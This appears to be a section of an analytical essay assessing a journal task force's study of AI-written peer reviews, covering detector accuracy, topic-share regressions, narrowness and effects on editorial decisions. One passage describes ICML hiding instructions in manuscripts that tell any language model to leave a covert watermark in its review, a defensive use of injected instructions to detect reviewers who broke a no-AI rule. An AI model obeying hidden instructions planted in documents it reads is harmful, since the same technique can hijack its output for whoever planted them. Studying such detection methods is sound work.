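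Polishing caused the opposite problem, since Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human". It was much less likely to flag these reviews than the reworded abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test, probably because Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the content and discarded versions that had grown by more than a quarter. When they dropped such safeguards, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results "AI".

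The task force used a slightly later version of Pangram and used scores instead of labels, so these rates don't apply exactly. They still suggest that the journal's 30% leaves out many reviewers who only had a chatbot tidy their prose, and that some of the reviews scoring 70% or more contain a person's own assessment.

A second detector agrees that AI use is common at ICLR but not on how much of it is full generation. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compares the two tools on reviews of about 600 papers from the 2026 conference:

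| Category | Pangram's EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| AI-refined | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

The true origin of these reviews is unknown, so the comparison can't show which tool is right.

Organisers can also catch AI use without judging the prose. ICML, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 manuscripts for any language model to leave a covert watermark in the review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. A journal could use the same method to check Pangram's scores, but it would miss reviewers who use a chatbot without giving it the manuscript file.

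### Counting words about theory and data

To measure what reviewers write about, the task force counted words from five lists:

- **Theory:** "mechanism", "framework", "hypothesis"
- **Contribution:** "novel", "gap", "implications"
- **Clarity:** "unclear", "confusing", "well-written"
- **Data:** "sample", "survey", "interview"
- **Empirics:** "regression", "endogeneity", "robustness"

It then converted the counts into shares, so that a long review doesn't score higher on everything. The regression for each share has the form

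$$y_{r,m} = \alpha_m + \gamma_r + \beta\,\text{AI}_{r,m} + \varepsilon_{r,m}$$

where $y_{r,m}$ is, for example, the theory share in reviewer $r$'s report on manuscript $m$. The fixed effect $\alpha_m$ removes whatever the reviews of one manuscript have in common, and $\gamma_r$ removes each reviewer's usual habits. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between a fully AI-written review and a fully human one:

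| Outcome | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | +0.25 SD | 0.11 |
| Contribution | +0.13 SD | 0.12 |
| Clarity | −0.02 SD | 0.10 |
| Data | −0.28 SD | 0.11 |
| Empirics | −0.10 SD | 0.11 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −2.39 SD | 0.11 |
| Length | +27 words | 48 |

Comparing reviews of the same paper is a stronger design than any of the comparisons for submissions. The paper's quality can't explain why one reviewer writes about theory and another about data. The task force couldn't hold the research constant when it compared AI-written papers with human ones, because each manuscript has only one abstract.

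The design can't control for why a reviewer uses AI for one paper and not for the next. A reviewer who doesn't follow a paper's statistics, or who is short of time, may use a chatbot and also avoid commenting on the data. The estimates would then partly reflect the reviewer's difficulty with that paper.

The shifts in topic are also small. If the shares follow a bell curve, a fully AI-written review would have a higher theory share than a human one about 57% of the time, versus 50% if there were no difference. The p-values are roughly 0.02 for theory and 0.01 for data. Because five topics were tested, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.01. The results are suggestive, and repeating the analysis on another year of reviews would help test them.

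A bigger difficulty is that AI may change a reviewer's vocabulary without changing the criticism. A chatbot might turn "Why would this happen?" into "The causal mechanism requires further theorization," which adds at least two theory words to a sentence that had none. The lists also include "organization" and "structure" as clarity words, which is awkward for a journal about organizations, and praise counts the same as criticism.

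Readers can check how much this matters by applying the task force's lists, which are in its online appendix, to the reviews that Saha and colleagues published in both original and AI-polished versions. If polishing alone raises the theory share, some of the +0.25 comes from wording. The test would be imperfect because those reviews are about machine learning, but it requires no confidential data.

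The fall in readability is more than 20 times its standard error, far too large to be chance. It cannot be compared directly with the 0.95 for abstracts by the same author, because the two figures use different standard deviations. Scores for long texts usually vary less, so the same drop in Flesch points can amount to more standard deviations. Formatting may also contribute to the fall. Emi notes that AI reviews favour short headings followed by a colon, and lines without full stops lower the Flesch score.

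### Whether AI reviews are narrower

The task force bases its claim of narrowness on a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of the five topic shares that vary most across reviews. The first combination separates reviews about data and empirics from reviews about theory. The second separates theory and data from clarity and contribution. Each review is plotted on these two axes, and an ellipse encloses about 95% of each group. The ellipse for reviews scoring 70% or more was smaller than the one for reviews scoring 0%, even when each group had 188 reviews.

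The chart's two axes capture 33.0% and 27.6% of the variation, so the chart omits nearly 40%. Five shares that add up to 100% can vary in only four independent ways, so two of those would capture 50% even if the topics followed no pattern.

The ellipse also measures how much reviews differ from one another, not how broad each one is. For example, one human review might have 80% theory words and 20% data words and another the reverse, while two AI reviews each split evenly. The human reviews would be far apart on the chart and the AI reviews would be at the same point, even though each AI review is more balanced. The chart therefore supports the claim that AI reviews resemble each other in their mix of topics, but neither the chart nor any count of topic words can show that an AI review makes fewer kinds of judgment.

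Part of the clustering could be a statistical artifact. If AI reviews contain more of the listed words, their shares vary less by chance. A true share of 30% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points in a review with 30 listed words and about 6 points in one with 60.

Baumann and colleagues provide better evidence that AI-generated reviews are more alike. They turned all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews into embeddings, which reflect meaning as well as wording, and compared reviews of different papers. The average similarity was 0.486 among reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated and 0.467 among the rest. The gap is modest, but it grew when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

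The gap was much larger for reviews that the researchers generated with GPT-5.1 and Claude for 60 papers. The similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for human reviewers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

Similar reviews are a problem even if each one is good, because an editor asks for several in order to get independent opinions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately rely on similar language models will make correlated errors. If $m$ reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

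$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.5. At Organization Science, reviews scoring 70% or more are still so rare that few manuscripts can have received two of them.

### Whether AI reviews affect decisions

The AI scores of a manuscript's reviews did not predict its rejection. After adjustment for the quarter and the manuscript's own AI score, editors were 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject a paper with only AI-written reviews than one with only human-written reviews (standard error 6.1 points). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +15 points, so the result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. For the more common case of one AI-written review out of three, the interval runs from about −3 to +5 points. The task force reports similar results from comparing manuscripts that had at least one review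 scoring 70% or more with those that had none.

Gartenberg and colleagues infer that editors are "very likely" ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgment or on the human reviewers. The regression doesn't test this, because it measures only whether AI reviews push decisions in one direction on average. If AI reviews recommend rejection about as often as human ones, editors could follow every AI review and the coefficient would still be zero.

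AI reviews could also help some papers and hurt others. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four language models review 200 articles that leading journals had published in 2026. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. If reviewers at Organization Science use different models, harsh and lenient reviews could cancel out in the average but still change the decisions on individual papers.

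Thiel sees the null result as a mild argument for AI reviewing. She suggests that if reviewers' uncontrolled use of AI is already neutral, a transparent system that the journal trains itself might do considerably better. She is right that the data show no systematic distortion, but "neutral" is too generous, because the rejection rate could stay the same even if the journal wrongly accepted more papers and wrongly rejected more.

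Reviewers also recommend a decision, so the journal could test the task force's inference directly. If editors discount AI reviews, their decisions should follow the recommendations in those reviews less closely than those in human reviews.

Baumann and colleagues made a similar comparison at ICLR, using 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review. They measured how often an accepted paper had a higher average reviewer score than a rejected one. This happened 82% of the time with human review scores and 71% with AI review scores. The human averages probably draw on more reviews per paper, which alone would make them more accurate. Still, 71% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and it would be surprising if decision-makers had ignored the AI reviews entirely.

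Reviews can also affect how papers are revised. Authors invited to revise have to respond to the reviewers' comments, and the task force worries that reviews with a narrower focus will lead to worse revisions, though it has no data on this yet.

### Whether AI reviews are worse

The task force concludes that AI reviews are "not equivalent to (or better than) human reviews". It bases this on the reviews' readability and topics, since nobody rated their accuracy or usefulness. Researchers who generate AI reviews themselves can measure those qualities, and several such studies have found that the AI reviews do well.

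*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the two researchers could construct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

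Other comparisons of AI and human reviews are more mixed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in BMJ Open in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, which fits the task force's view. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews were AI-written. AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each paper's human reviews. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

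How well AI finds flaws in papers depends heavily on the model. When Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of the 200 published articles, the best of the four models found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst found 17.0%. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

These studies measure what a language model can do when researchers choose the model and write the instructions. The journal's data come from what busy reviewers submitted between late 2022 and early 2026, using whatever chatbot and prompt they had. The task force's general claim about AI reviews is therefore too broad, but reviews at the journal could still have got worse. To check whether they did, editors could rate a few hundred past reviews for accuracy and usefulness without seeing their dates or AI scores.
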